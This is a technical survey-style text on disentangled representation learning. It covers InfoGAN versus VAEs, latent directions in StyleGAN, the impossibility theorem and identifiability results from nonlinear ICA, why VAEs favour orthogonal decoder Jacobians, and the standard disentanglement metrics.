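Apart from the digit classifier, Chen and colleagues' evidence for disentanglement was mostly rows of images in which one code varied. For the faces and chairs, they ran the model five times and showed the result closest to those of earlier work that used labels. They also used different training settings for different factors. On chairs, the weight on the continuous code was 10 when it captured rotation and 0.05 when it captured width. The rotation code turned different types of chair by different amounts, so its value alone did not give the angle.

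Such rows can show that a model has failed, but Kim and Mnih consider them too subjective for comparing methods. A fair comparison would need rows from many starting images, many runs and many points in training. A code could also appear to change only one factor when the row starts from one image, but change several when it starts from another.

### Comparisons with VAEs

Kim and Mnih tested InfoWGAN-GP, a version of InfoGAN that trains more stably, on dSprites. They gave it four continuous codes and a three-way code for the three shapes, and tried many settings with ten runs each. The disentanglement scores were low. Even the best run captured only size, and it put information about position into the code meant for shape. However, they had not tuned the network's architecture much.

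In an earlier publication, InfoGAN scored 0.59 on Kim and Mnih's disentanglement metric. Lin and colleagues started from the same implementation, added standard techniques for stabilising GANs and used five continuous codes. With these changes, InfoGAN averaged 0.82 over 50 runs.

InfoGAN-CR adds a contrastive task to InfoGAN. The generator makes two images that share the value of one code while the others vary, and another network predicts which code they share. Training rewards the generator for making this prediction easy. The table gives the InfoGAN-CR paper's results on dSprites, including the mutual information gap (MIG), which is high if one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent. Both scores in the table have a maximum of 1.

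| Model | Kim and Mnih's score | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE (γ = 40) | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| InfoGAN, retuned | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.37 |

GANs are therefore not inherently worse than VAEs at disentangling, but which does better depends on the score used. The GANs also had as many codes as there were true factors, an advantage that Zhu and colleagues point out for InfoGAN-CR, whereas FactorVAE had ten latents for five factors.

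The contrastive task does not remove the ambiguity in principle. A network that recovers every code exactly can compare the two images' codes and find the one that matches, however the generator has mixed the factors. The gain must therefore come from what real networks learn easily. Adding FactorVAE's total-correlation penalty to InfoGAN-CR lowered the disentanglement score in a small test with four runs.

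Lin and colleagues also made a dataset of 1,080 images of a white disc, placed at every combination of 27 distances from the centre and 40 angles. Distance and angle are exactly independent in these images, but horizontal and vertical position are not, so assuming independence favours describing the disc's position by distance and angle. FactorVAE, InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR each had two latents, and all three still mixed distance with angle.

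In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained InfoGAN-CR on images of a teapot in every possible orientation. Across several runs, it learned roughly the same rotation axes, with the vertical as reference. They suspected that the overhead lamp in the simulated scene was the cause. When they placed the light at random for each image, the model no longer learned consistent axes, which showed that its seemingly natural description of the teapot's orientation had depended on the lighting. FactorVAE had similar trouble with the randomly placed light.

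Another approach, used in *High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation* (2020), takes the latents from a VAE and uses a GAN to generate sharper images from them. In the paper's tests on variants of dSprites, β-VAE and FactorVAE disentangled better than InfoGAN.

### Searching for directions in an ordinary GAN

Later work often dropped InfoGAN's reward and looked for factors in a GAN after training. StyleGAN, a widely used image generator, passes its noise through a small network to produce a "style vector", then builds the image from that vector. A factor might correspond to a direction in the space of style vectors even if no single coordinate corresponds to it.

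Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, compared four ways to find such directions in StyleGAN2:

- GANspace takes the directions in which the style vectors vary most.
- ClosedForm takes those that most strongly affect the generator's first layer.
- DeepSpectral does the same for a deeper layer, using its Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input.
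- LatentDiscovery learns directions whose effects another network can tell apart.

They kept ten directions from each method. A GAN has no encoder for real images, so they trained an encoder on 500,000 generated images to predict each image's position along each direction.

On Isaac3D, a set of synthetic images with nine factors, ClosedForm reached a MIG of 0.45 with a single trained GAN. Info-StyleGAN, which combines InfoGAN and StyleGAN and comes from *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (2020), reached 0.40 with its smaller network and 0.33 with its larger one. On 3D Shapes, where Khrulkov and colleagues trained eight GANs, average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.40 depending on the search method. They were surprised that some directions followed a single factor almost perfectly, and had no theory to explain it.

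*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (Ren, Tao and colleagues, 2021) introduces DisCo, which trains the directions and the encoder together. DisCo moves along a direction and compares the encodings of the images before and after. It rewards changes in the encoding that are similar for the same direction, different for different directions, and limited to one latent. Over 25 runs on 3D Shapes, DisCo averaged a MIG of 0.51, compared with 0.43 for FactorVAE and 0.30 for InfoGAN-CR. DisCo also had the highest MIG on MPI3D, which shows a robot arm holding objects, but it was only 0.22.

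These methods still need a person to decide what each direction means. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), which introduced LatentDiscovery, a person looked through 128 directions and picked the most interesting ones in about ten minutes. One direction seemed to remove the background, but it blanked the whole image if there was no clear object in the foreground.

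*Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) applied the idea of directions to autoencoders, scoring a model by the latent-space directions that correspond to known factors instead of by single latents. In one model of 3D Shapes, the directions hardly overlapped, except that object colour varied slightly with shape. Using directions can reveal factors that single latents would miss, but finding them requires already knowing the factors.

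## Why independence does not single out the true factors

To find the true factors without labels, a method needs something in the data that distinguishes them from mixtures of them. Independence alone is not enough, because any set of independent factors has infinitely many mixtures that are also independent and explain the data equally well.

### Mass and charge

Suppose a dataset shows particles that differ in mass and charge, and each observation contains enough detail to determine both. Let m and q be the standardised mass and charge (subtract the average, then divide by the standard deviation), and suppose they are independent Gaussians. Now define

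u = (m + q)/√2
v = (m − q)/√2

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance ½(1 + 1) = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of m minus half the variance of q, which is zero. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so u and v are independent standard Gaussians, just like m and q.

Any decoder that takes m and q has a counterpart that takes u and v. The counterpart first computes m = (u + v)/√2 and q = (u − v)/√2 and then does what the original did, so it produces the same observations with the same frequencies. A neural network doesn't need an extra layer for this because, as *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) points out, the first layer can absorb the rotation into its weights.

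Yet u and v are entangled. Raising a particle's charge by one standard deviation while holding its mass fixed raises u by 0.71 and lowers v by 0.71. Rotations by angles other than 45 degrees also keep the variables independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) notes that many VAEs and GANs create this problem by assuming Gaussian latents. Linear ICA avoids it by requiring non-Gaussian sources, but that requirement is not enough when the decoder can be nonlinear.

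### Factors that are not Gaussian

Suppose instead that mass and charge are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any continuous factor can be spread evenly this way by applying its cumulative distribution function, which replaces each value with its percentile (the share of the data at or below it).

Plotted against each other, the two factors fill a square. A plain rotation would turn the square into a diamond, and linear ICA would detect the resulting dependence. But a nonlinear function can rotate the points and still end up with a square. Take a particle with mass 0.90 and charge 0.60:

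1. Replace each number with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile. This gives 1.28 and 0.25.
2. Rotate by taking the sum and difference, each divided by √2. This gives 1.09 and 0.73.
3. Turn the results back into percentiles. This gives 0.86 and 0.77.

The same steps for two more particles give:

| Mass, charge | As Gaussian values | After rotation | New latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60 | 1.28, 0.25 | 1.09, 0.73 | 0.86, 0.77 |
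| 0.90, 0.30 | 1.28, −0.52 | 0.54, 1.28 | 0.70, 0.90 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.00, 0.25 | 0.18, −0.18 | 0.57, 0.43 |

The first two particles differ only in charge, and the first and third only in mass, but both latents differ in each pair. Over the whole dataset, the new latents are again independent and spread evenly over the square, because the first step produces independent Gaussians, the rotation keeps them independent and Gaussian, and the last step transforms each one separately.

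### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for any number of factors above one. Let z be a vector of d > 1 factors whose density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the range of z to itself, such that

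- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u in that range, so f(z) has the same distribution as z
- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every u, so every new latent responds to every factor

The proof uses the three steps above:

f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u))))

Here g turns each factor into its percentile, h turns each percentile into a Gaussian value, and A is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. Since g and h act on each coordinate separately, every entry of f's Jacobian is the matching entry of A multiplied by nonzero slopes.

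There are infinitely many such matrices. Locatello and colleagues take A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). Every α between 0 and ½ gives a suitable matrix. With two factors and α ≈ 0.146, the new variables are (m − q)/√2 and −(m + q)/√2, which are the variables v and u from the first example with one sign flipped.

Suppose a method recovers z perfectly from the observations. The same observations could have come from true factors f(z), through a decoder that first undoes f. The method would still return z, but each component of z would now mix all the true factors. The method is therefore right only in the first case, and the observations can't show which case holds.

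### The older result from nonlinear ICA

Locatello and colleagues remark that their theorem may not surprise readers who know ICA. Georges Darmois, whose theorem underlies linear ICA, had already given a recipe for making independent components in the early 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. For two observed variables, the recipe keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its percentile among observations that have the same x₁:

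g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the general version, which replaces each further variable with its percentile among observations that have the same values for all the components constructed so far.

The recipe can start from any variable, so at the cocktail party, the first microphone's recording would count as an independent component even though it contains both voices. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd.

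*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the recipe also produces independent components when the true factors are dependent. Suppose standardised mass m and charge q are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. Among particles of mass m, the average charge is 0.8m and the standard deviation is 0.6, so r = (q − 0.8m)/0.6 is independent of m. r measures how unusual a particle's charge is for its mass, and raising the mass by 1 at constant charge lowers r by 1.33. Starting from charge instead gives q and (m − 0.8q)/0.6. The components in each pair are exactly independent, but neither is the pair of mass and charge. Finding independent latents is therefore no evidence that the true factors are independent.

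Sometimes two descriptions of the same data both seem natural, and each has independent factors. If darts scatter around a bullseye in a round Gaussian cloud, the horizontal and vertical errors are independent, and so are the distance from the centre and the direction. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) uses polar coordinates in this way for any smooth distribution that looks the same after every rotation.

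Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers only factorised priors, though they expected it to extend to others. Khemakhem and colleagues use the older result to extend it. They turn the dependent latents into independent Gaussians with the recipe, rotate the Gaussians, and then reverse the recipe. The new latents have the same distribution as the original ones, including the dependences. A more realistic prior therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity unless it also uses another observed variable, such as a label.

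### Why more data or a better penalty does not help

The true factors and their remixed versions imply exactly the same frequency for every observation. More data makes the estimate of these frequencies more accurate, but even an infinite dataset would not show which factors are the true ones. A larger network does not help either, because the additional decoders it can represent include ones that undo a remixing.

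A better estimate of total correlation doesn't help either, because it is exactly zero for both sets of latents. In a noise-free model with an invertible decoder, and with priors that match the distribution of each latent, a derivation by Khemakhem and colleagues gives

average log p(x) = −TC(z) − H(x)

where H(x) is the entropy of the data. The model can't change H(x), so fitting the data as well as possible already means making the total correlation as small as possible. InfoGAN's reward is also the same for both sets of latents.

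Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested this with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that give the exact probability of each observation. They trained 720 flows on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Flows trained with no restriction on the decoder consistently failed to recover the factors, although they fitted the data as well as those trained with one.

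With real data the true factors are usually unknown, but we can check whether repeated runs agree. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) trained ten flows from different random starting points on the daily stock returns of 15 companies, then matched the latents of every pair of flows and measured their average correlation. The average was 0.52 with a Gaussian prior and 0.87 with a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak. Low agreement means that at least some runs missed the true factors, though high agreement doesn't prove that the latents are the true factors.

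Even labels for part of the data may not be enough to identify the true factors. Buchholz and colleagues consider factors spread evenly over a cube and remix them by rotating only the points inside a ball. This remixing is similar to the one that makes InfoGAN's two continuous codes ambiguous. Points outside the ball do not move, so labelled examples from near the edges of the cube would not reveal the remixing.

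### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about arbitrary generative models. It assumes the decoder that undoes f is as acceptable as the original, but a restriction on decoders may exclude the one that undoes f. The theorem also proves only that entangled solutions exist, not how often training finds them. Locatello and colleagues studied that empirically by training more than 12,000 models. Finally, the theorem assumes we have only a fixed set of observations, whereas an experimenter who could change charge alone would soon notice that both latents change.

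Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement needs two kinds of inductive bias. The model must favour a particular solution, and the data must be such that this solution is the true one. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) similarly states that recovering identifiability requires extra structure. The table lists some known options, mainly from Buchholz and colleagues, Khemakhem and colleagues, Manring and Huang, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), and *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025). "Yes" means that the data determine the factors up to harmless changes, under further technical conditions.

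| Decoder | Assumption about the factors | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth invertible function | Independent | No |
| Linear | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Yes |
| Linear mixing, then a separate distortion of each sensor | Independent | Yes |
| Preserves volumes | Independent | No |
| Preserves angles | Three or more, independent, at most one Gaussian | Yes |
| Different factors change the observation in perpendicular directions | Independent | Only with further conditions |
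| Each factor affects only some observed variables, in a suitable pattern | Independent | Yes |
| Piecewise linear | Independent mixtures of Gaussians | Yes |
| Real analytic (extremely smooth) | Independent, density with a kink | Yes |
| Each factor affects its own set of pixels | May be dependent | Yes |
| Any invertible function | Independent given an observed time, label or condition that changes their distributions enough | Yes |

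Restricting the function that mixes the factors identifies them only if the restriction is tight enough. Buchholz and colleagues proved that requiring the function to preserve volume still leaves infinitely many remixings. They compared such functions to the flow of an incompressible fluid, which can still be stirred. Preserving angles is much stricter. With three factors and three observed variables, it imposes five equations on the Jacobian at every point, whereas preserving volume imposes one. Only shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescalings, inversions (which swap the inside and outside of a sphere) and combinations of these satisfy all five. They cannot remix independent factors unless at least two of the factors are Gaussian.

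Manring and Huang use a milder restriction, that the function be real analytic, which means it equals its own Taylor series around every point. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh meet this restriction. The Laplace density has a kink at its peak, where its slope jumps from positive to negative. The remixing function in the impossibility theorem is built from the factors' cumulative distributions, so the kink prevents it from being real analytic. Manring and Huang proved that no real analytic remixing keeps the distribution except reordering, sign changes and shifts.

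They tested the theorem on simulated data with 15 sources and two kinds of mixing. The average correlation between true and recovered sources was 0.965 and 0.925 for Laplace sources, but only 0.514 and 0.503 for Gaussian ones. A Laplace distribution with its tails cut off also meets the theorem's conditions, but its correlations were only 0.484 and 0.469. Over a bounded range, a real analytic network can come arbitrarily close to the remixing that the theorem rules out, so ruling out only the exact version does little to help recover the sources. This matters for physical data because many physical quantities are bounded, such as an object's position within a camera's view.

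Matthes and colleagues define factors by how they act on the observation, so the factors don't need to be independent. In the simplest case, each factor changes its own set of pixels. A weaker condition lets the sets overlap as long as no set contains another, which allows for shadows and partly hidden objects. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) also works with the Jacobian, and requires the factors to influence the observed variables in sufficiently different ways. It is plausible that two objects in a scene change separate pixels, but not that the mass and charge of one particle do, since both alter the particle's path.

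Mass and charge may not even satisfy the more basic assumption that different factor values produce different observations. In a known electric field, with no other forces, a particle's acceleration depends only on the ratio of charge to mass. Doubling both leaves the path unchanged, so no restriction on the decoder could make it possible to recover them separately from recordings of the path.

A restriction built into the network must also hold for the process that generated the data. Manring and Huang warn that a flexible network can fit data from a process that breaks the restriction, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to its latents. They tried the piecewise linear option, with mixtures of Gaussians, on the stock returns. The average correlation between runs was 0.48, and they concluded that these data don't meet the method's assumptions. In their view, recovering the factors requires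 knowing "something substantive about the generating function".

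## Why a VAE sometimes finds the right axes anyway

A standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation, and independence alone isn't enough to distinguish the true factors from remixed ones. Yet Higgins and colleagues' model used a separate latent for each of horizontal position, vertical position and size, and other VAEs often do something similar. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a simplification in the encoder, which adds noise to each latent independently. Designers probably chose independent noise because it makes the calculations easier, but it also makes the objective depend on how the latents are rotated.

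### Independent noise favours perpendicular effects

Each column of the decoder's Jacobian lists how fast every pixel changes as one latent changes. The column's length measures how strongly that latent affects the image, and its direction shows which pixels change and in what proportions. Two latents that change entirely different pixels have orthogonal columns.

Suppose the encoder's noise is small enough for the decoder to be nearly linear over its range. If |cⱼ| is the length of column j, noise with standard deviation σⱼ adds |cⱼ|²σⱼ² to the average squared error. For small σⱼ, the noise also contributes about −ln σⱼ to the KL term. If s² is the variance that the decoder assumes for each pixel, the part of the loss that depends on the noise is

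Σⱼ [ |cⱼ|²σⱼ² / (2s²) − β ln σⱼ ]

This is smallest when σⱼ = s√β / |cⱼ|, so a latent with twice the effect on the image gets half the noise. The error term then equals β/2 for every latent, and what remains is

β ln(|c₁| × … × |c_d|) + constant

The loss therefore depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latents changes the columns but not the volume of the box they span (with two latents, the area of a parallelogram). The product of the lengths equals this volume if the columns are perpendicular and is larger otherwise, so the best rotation makes them perpendicular.

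For example, a decoder for two-pixel images might have columns (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their lengths are 2 and 1, and the product is 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the columns are (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). Both are 1.58 long, so the product is 2.5. With β = 1, the rotation raises the loss by ln(2.5/2) = ln 1.25, or about 0.22 nats per image.

The rotation does not change the probability the model assigns to the image. But the noise in the exact posterior now has a correlation of 0.6 between the two latents, which the encoder can't reproduce. The 0.22 nats are the KL divergence between the closest posterior the encoder can produce and the exact one. If the encoder could produce correlated noise, this divergence would be zero, which is why Mathieu and colleagues, whose proof allowed such noise, found no preferred rotation.

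Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of this for nonlinear decoders. They held the KL term and the reconstruction error without noise fixed, and minimised the error that the noise adds. At every minimum, the decoder's Jacobian has orthogonal columns at every data point. However, the proof lets the latents rotate separately at each point, which a single network may not be able to do. It also assumes that each latent is either precise or ignored by the decoder. In their experiments, the simplified KL term that this assumption gives stayed within 3% of the real one for at least 90% of training.

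They also trained a β-VAE whose encoder could produce correlated noise. The table shows results on dSprites, with a disentanglement score similar to MIG and a measure of how far the decoder is from having orthogonal columns:

| Model | Disentanglement | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |

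Allowing correlated noise removed most of β-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder. When Simon and colleagues ran a similar test with an even more flexible posterior, average MIG over ten runs fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3D Shapes and from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites. A flexible posterior can match the factorised prior more closely, so if independence were the main cause of disentanglement, the scores should have risen.

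### Equal effects leave the axes undetermined

If two perpendicular columns have the same length, they stay perpendicular and equally long after any rotation. The product doesn't change, so nothing in this argument favours one pair of axes. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with linear VAEs on points spread evenly over a rectangle, whose sides were the two factors. The costs in the table follow from the formula above, with β = 1:

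| Ratio of the sides | Cost of a 45° rotation (nats) | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.080 | 0.98 |

When the sides were equal, each restart found a different rotation. Linear ICA could have recovered these factors, since they are independent and not Gaussian. The VAE behaves more like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. A square has the same variance in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes there either. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) proves that linear VAEs find the same axes as PCA under a simplified objective.

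A nonlinear decoder can sometimes make a VAE favour one set of axes over rotated versions of it. To map a Gaussian latent to evenly spread positions, the decoder has to move the object less per latent step near the edge of the picture than in the middle. For an object at mid-height near the left edge, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian for horizontal and vertical position therefore differ in length, which favours these axes. This may help explain why VAEs can separate the two positions on dSprites.

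### Small changes to the images can destroy the alignment

The noise covers only a small region around each image's code, so the choice of axes depends on the differences between similar images. Zietlow and colleagues used this to disrupt the alignment without changing the factors. They trained β-VAE several times and kept the most disentangled and most entangled models. They then trained another network to add to each image a faint pattern calculated from its true factors. The patterns made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled latents and harder from the disentangled ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes.

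The table gives the average MIG over ten runs on 3D Shapes. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size.

| Method | Original images | With patterns | With random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The patterns did not harm PCL (permutation contrastive learning), which is not a VAE and learns from the order of images in a sequence. SlowVAE also uses changes over time, which in theory can identify the factors, but its score still fell sharply. In practice, it must have relied on the same local structure as the other VAEs.

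The results on dSprites are less clear. β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the patterns, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. Random noise lowered FactorVAE's score more than the patterns did. dSprites images differ in relatively few pixels, so noise can hide a factor such as rotation.

Retuning the models helped little. Much stronger regularisation restored some disentanglement on 3D Shapes, but only after the models had begun to leave necessary latents unused. Zietlow and colleagues left open whether real-world data have the convenient structure of these benchmarks. Michlo (2022), in *Disentanglement using VAEs resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data*, also attributes disentanglement mainly to how the data interact with the reconstruction term, and points to how researchers construct the standard datasets.

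### Why the alignment is unreliable

The argument so far treats the decoder as linear around each code. *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?* (Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla, 2024) instead models the decoder as a linear step followed by a nonlinear one. The paper proves that training favours orthogonal columns in the linear step, although the columns of the whole decoder need not be orthogonal. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this approximation had 4 to 15% lower error than a linear one. The paper describes the exact alignment of the latents as an open question.

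Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, uses an exact equation for the best Gaussian posterior. If Σ is its covariance matrix, J the Jacobian and I the identity matrix, then

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) × average of (JᵀJ − R)

The average is over the encoder's noise. JᵀJ contains the dot products of every pair of columns of J, so its off-diagonal entries are zero if the columns are orthogonal. R combines the reconstruction error with the decoder's curvature. Independent noise can match the best posterior only if the off-diagonal entries on the right-hand side are zero. The columns may still fail to be orthogonal at particular points, because these entries only have to be zero on average and entries of JᵀJ can cancel entries of R. Allen suggests this is why VAEs disentangle inconsistently. A larger β widens the posteriors, so the pressure towards orthogonality acts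 over more of the latent space.

In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with β when the noise was independent, but showed no clear trend when it could be correlated. Starting with β = 1 and lowering it to 0.001 during training gave both good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions.

Allen also shows that orthogonal columns are not enough for disentanglement, which he defines as splitting the distribution of decoded images into independent parts, one for each latent. Disentanglement also requires that the strength of each latent's effect not depend on the other latents. Even a moving square breaks this condition if its size varies, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one.

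### Orthogonal effects instead of independent factors

Simon and colleagues drop the independence assumption and define factors by their orthogonal effects on the observation. But orthogonality alone does not determine the factors. For example, a ball's location on a playing field can be described by its horizontal and vertical position or by its distance and direction from a fixed point, and the two factors in either pair have orthogonal effects on the location. They therefore also assume that every combination of factor values can occur, up to a separate rescaling of each factor. On a rectangular field, this assumption favours horizontal and vertical position, because the possible distances depend on the direction.

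They prove that these two assumptions identify the factors even if the factors are dependent. The proof also requires the decoder to be real analytic and invertible, and to lack certain interactions that appear only when several factors change together. The assumption about combinations allows altitude and temperature, for example, to be correlated, as they are in nature, because a heated room on a mountain is still possible.

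In experiments with normalizing flows, a penalty on non-orthogonal columns greatly improved recovery of the factors, often making it nearly perfect. It worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. But the data were simulated so that the factors had orthogonal effects and all combinations of their values occurred. Enforcing orthogonality efficiently on high-dimensional data such as images is still an open problem.

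A pendulum can violate the assumption about combinations. If the clips include every energy up to some maximum, the range of possible velocities narrows towards the ends of the widest swing, so the theorem does not guarantee that a model will recover angle and angular velocity.

### Choosing the rotation with ICA

If the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are all orthogonal and equally long, small latent steps of the same size change the image by the same amount in every direction. The VAE's noise then doesn't determine the rotation of the latents. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses linear ICA to choose the rotation after training.

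Different runs can learn the same latents without recovering the true factors. If the models' outputs agree and the decoder nearly preserves small distances, the latents from different runs match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus a small error. The error bound is proportional to √(2L + L²), where the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. With L = 0.01 the square root is 0.14, so even a slight distortion can matter. ICA can then remove the remaining rotation. To approximately recover the true factors, the factors must also be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that produces the images must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the images perfectly.

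A square of fixed size that moves sideways meets the condition on distances, because a small shift changes a thin strip of pixels on each side, and the number of changed pixels is the same wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, the condition holds only approximately.

Nelson and colleagues tested plain autoencoders on four image datasets. The table gives averages for three scores, each with a maximum of 1. The scores measure whether each latent encodes only one factor, whether the latents capture all the information about the factors, and whether each factor uses only one latent.

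| Model | One factor per latent | Information captured | One latent per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

ICA helped most on 3D Shapes, where it raised the first score from 0.34 to 0.79. On MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a real robot arm, it raised that score only from 0.42 to 0.44, and β-VAE scored slightly higher, at 0.45. The β-VAE results come from earlier work. The settings for all the models were chosen using the true factors, so these are best-case scores.

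They also applied ICA to a large model of cell images, to separate biological effects from differences between experiments. ICA made a classifier more accurate at recognising genetically altered cells in experiments it had not seen. Accuracy improved for all six genes, though by at most 0.025 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the true factors are unknown, this result shows that the choice of axes is useful, but not that ICA found the causes.

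### Pixels and physical laws

A VAE's axes depend on how much each quantity changes the pixels and in what direction. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) gives the example that moving a sprite usually affects more pixels than resizing it. That difference helps the VAE separate position from size, but is unrelated to their roles in a physical law.

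Suppose two balls of equal mass, joined by a spring, move along a line. The law of motion is simplest in terms of their centre of mass, which moves steadily, and their separation, which oscillates. But moving either ball changes only that ball's pixels, so the columns for the two positions are orthogonal. If the positions vary independently and equally widely, and one ball looks large enough that its column is twice as long as the other's, the example above applies. The loss is then 0.22 nats higher for centre of mass and separation than for the individual positions. If both balls looked the same size, this difference would disappear, although the physics would be unchanged.

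The preferred axes can also mix the factors. Suppose raising a particle's mass by one standard deviation changes two features of an image by 2 and 1, and raising its charge changes them by 1 and 2. Both columns have length √5, so the product of their lengths is 5. The entangled latents u = (m + q)/√2 and v = (m − q)/√2 have perpendicular columns of lengths 3 and 1, with a product of 3. If mass and charge are independent Gaussians, giving them separate latents adds ln(5/3), or 0.51 nats, to the loss compared with using u and v. A larger β increases this difference, and more data does not remove it. By Allen's definition, u and v are the disentangled factors here, because he counts only the directions that the distribution of images determines.

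A quantity that barely affects the image may not get a latent at all, even if it determines how the system will move next.

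## Measuring disentanglement, and the large tests on independent factors

Researchers can measure how well latents match the true factors only if they know those factors, so they test mostly on datasets whose creators set every factor, such as dSprites and 3D Shapes. There are several scores, and they can rank different models first. In the largest study, of more than 12,000 models, randomness in training explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the choice of method did.

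### The main scores

Two of the scores hold one factor fixed and look for a latent that stays constant. To compute the BetaVAE score, which Higgins and colleagues used on dSprites, the tester picks a factor at random and draws pairs of images that share its value but differ in everything else. The tester then takes the absolute differences between the latents of each pair and averages them over many pairs. Each average is one example for a linear classifier that predicts the shared factor, and the score is the classifier's accuracy. Locatello and colleagues average over 64 pairs and train the classifier on 10,000 such examples.

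The classifier can be right every time even if one factor has no latent, because it can identify that factor by elimination when the latents for all the other factors vary. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score avoids this problem. It takes a batch of images that share one factor's value and divides each latent's variance in the batch by its variance over the whole dataset. The latent with the smallest ratio counts as a vote for that factor. After many batches, a majority vote assigns each latent to a single factor, and the score is the share of new batches for which this assignment is right.

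The mutual information gap (MIG) starts from a factor and compares the two latents that carry the most information about it:

gap = (I(best latent; factor) − I(next latent; factor)) / H(factor)

Suppose a factor has an entropy of 1.5 nats and shares 1.2 nats of information with the most informative latent and 0.3 with the next. The gap is (1.2 − 0.3)/1.5 = 0.6, and MIG is the average gap over all factors. Kumar and colleagues' SAP score (separated attribute predictability) averages a similar gap in prediction accuracy. A simple model predicts each factor from one latent at a time, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the two best latents.

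DCI and modularity, both from 2018, start from a latent instead. DCI, by Eastwood and Williams, has three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The tester trains a model, often a set of decision trees, to predict each factor from all the latents, and records how important each latent is for each factor. In the notation of *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's importance that belongs to factor j. With M factors, the latent's disentanglement is

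Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_M pᵢⱼ

A latent's disentanglement score is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The model's score is an average that gives more weight to the more important latents. Completeness applies the same idea to factors, so it is highest if predicting each factor takes only one latent. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

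Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity also measures how far each latent captures a single factor, but it uses mutual information and squares the smaller shares. A latent whose importance is split 80%, 10% and 10% among three factors has a DCI disentanglement of 0.42. If its mutual information is split the same way, its modularity is 0.98.

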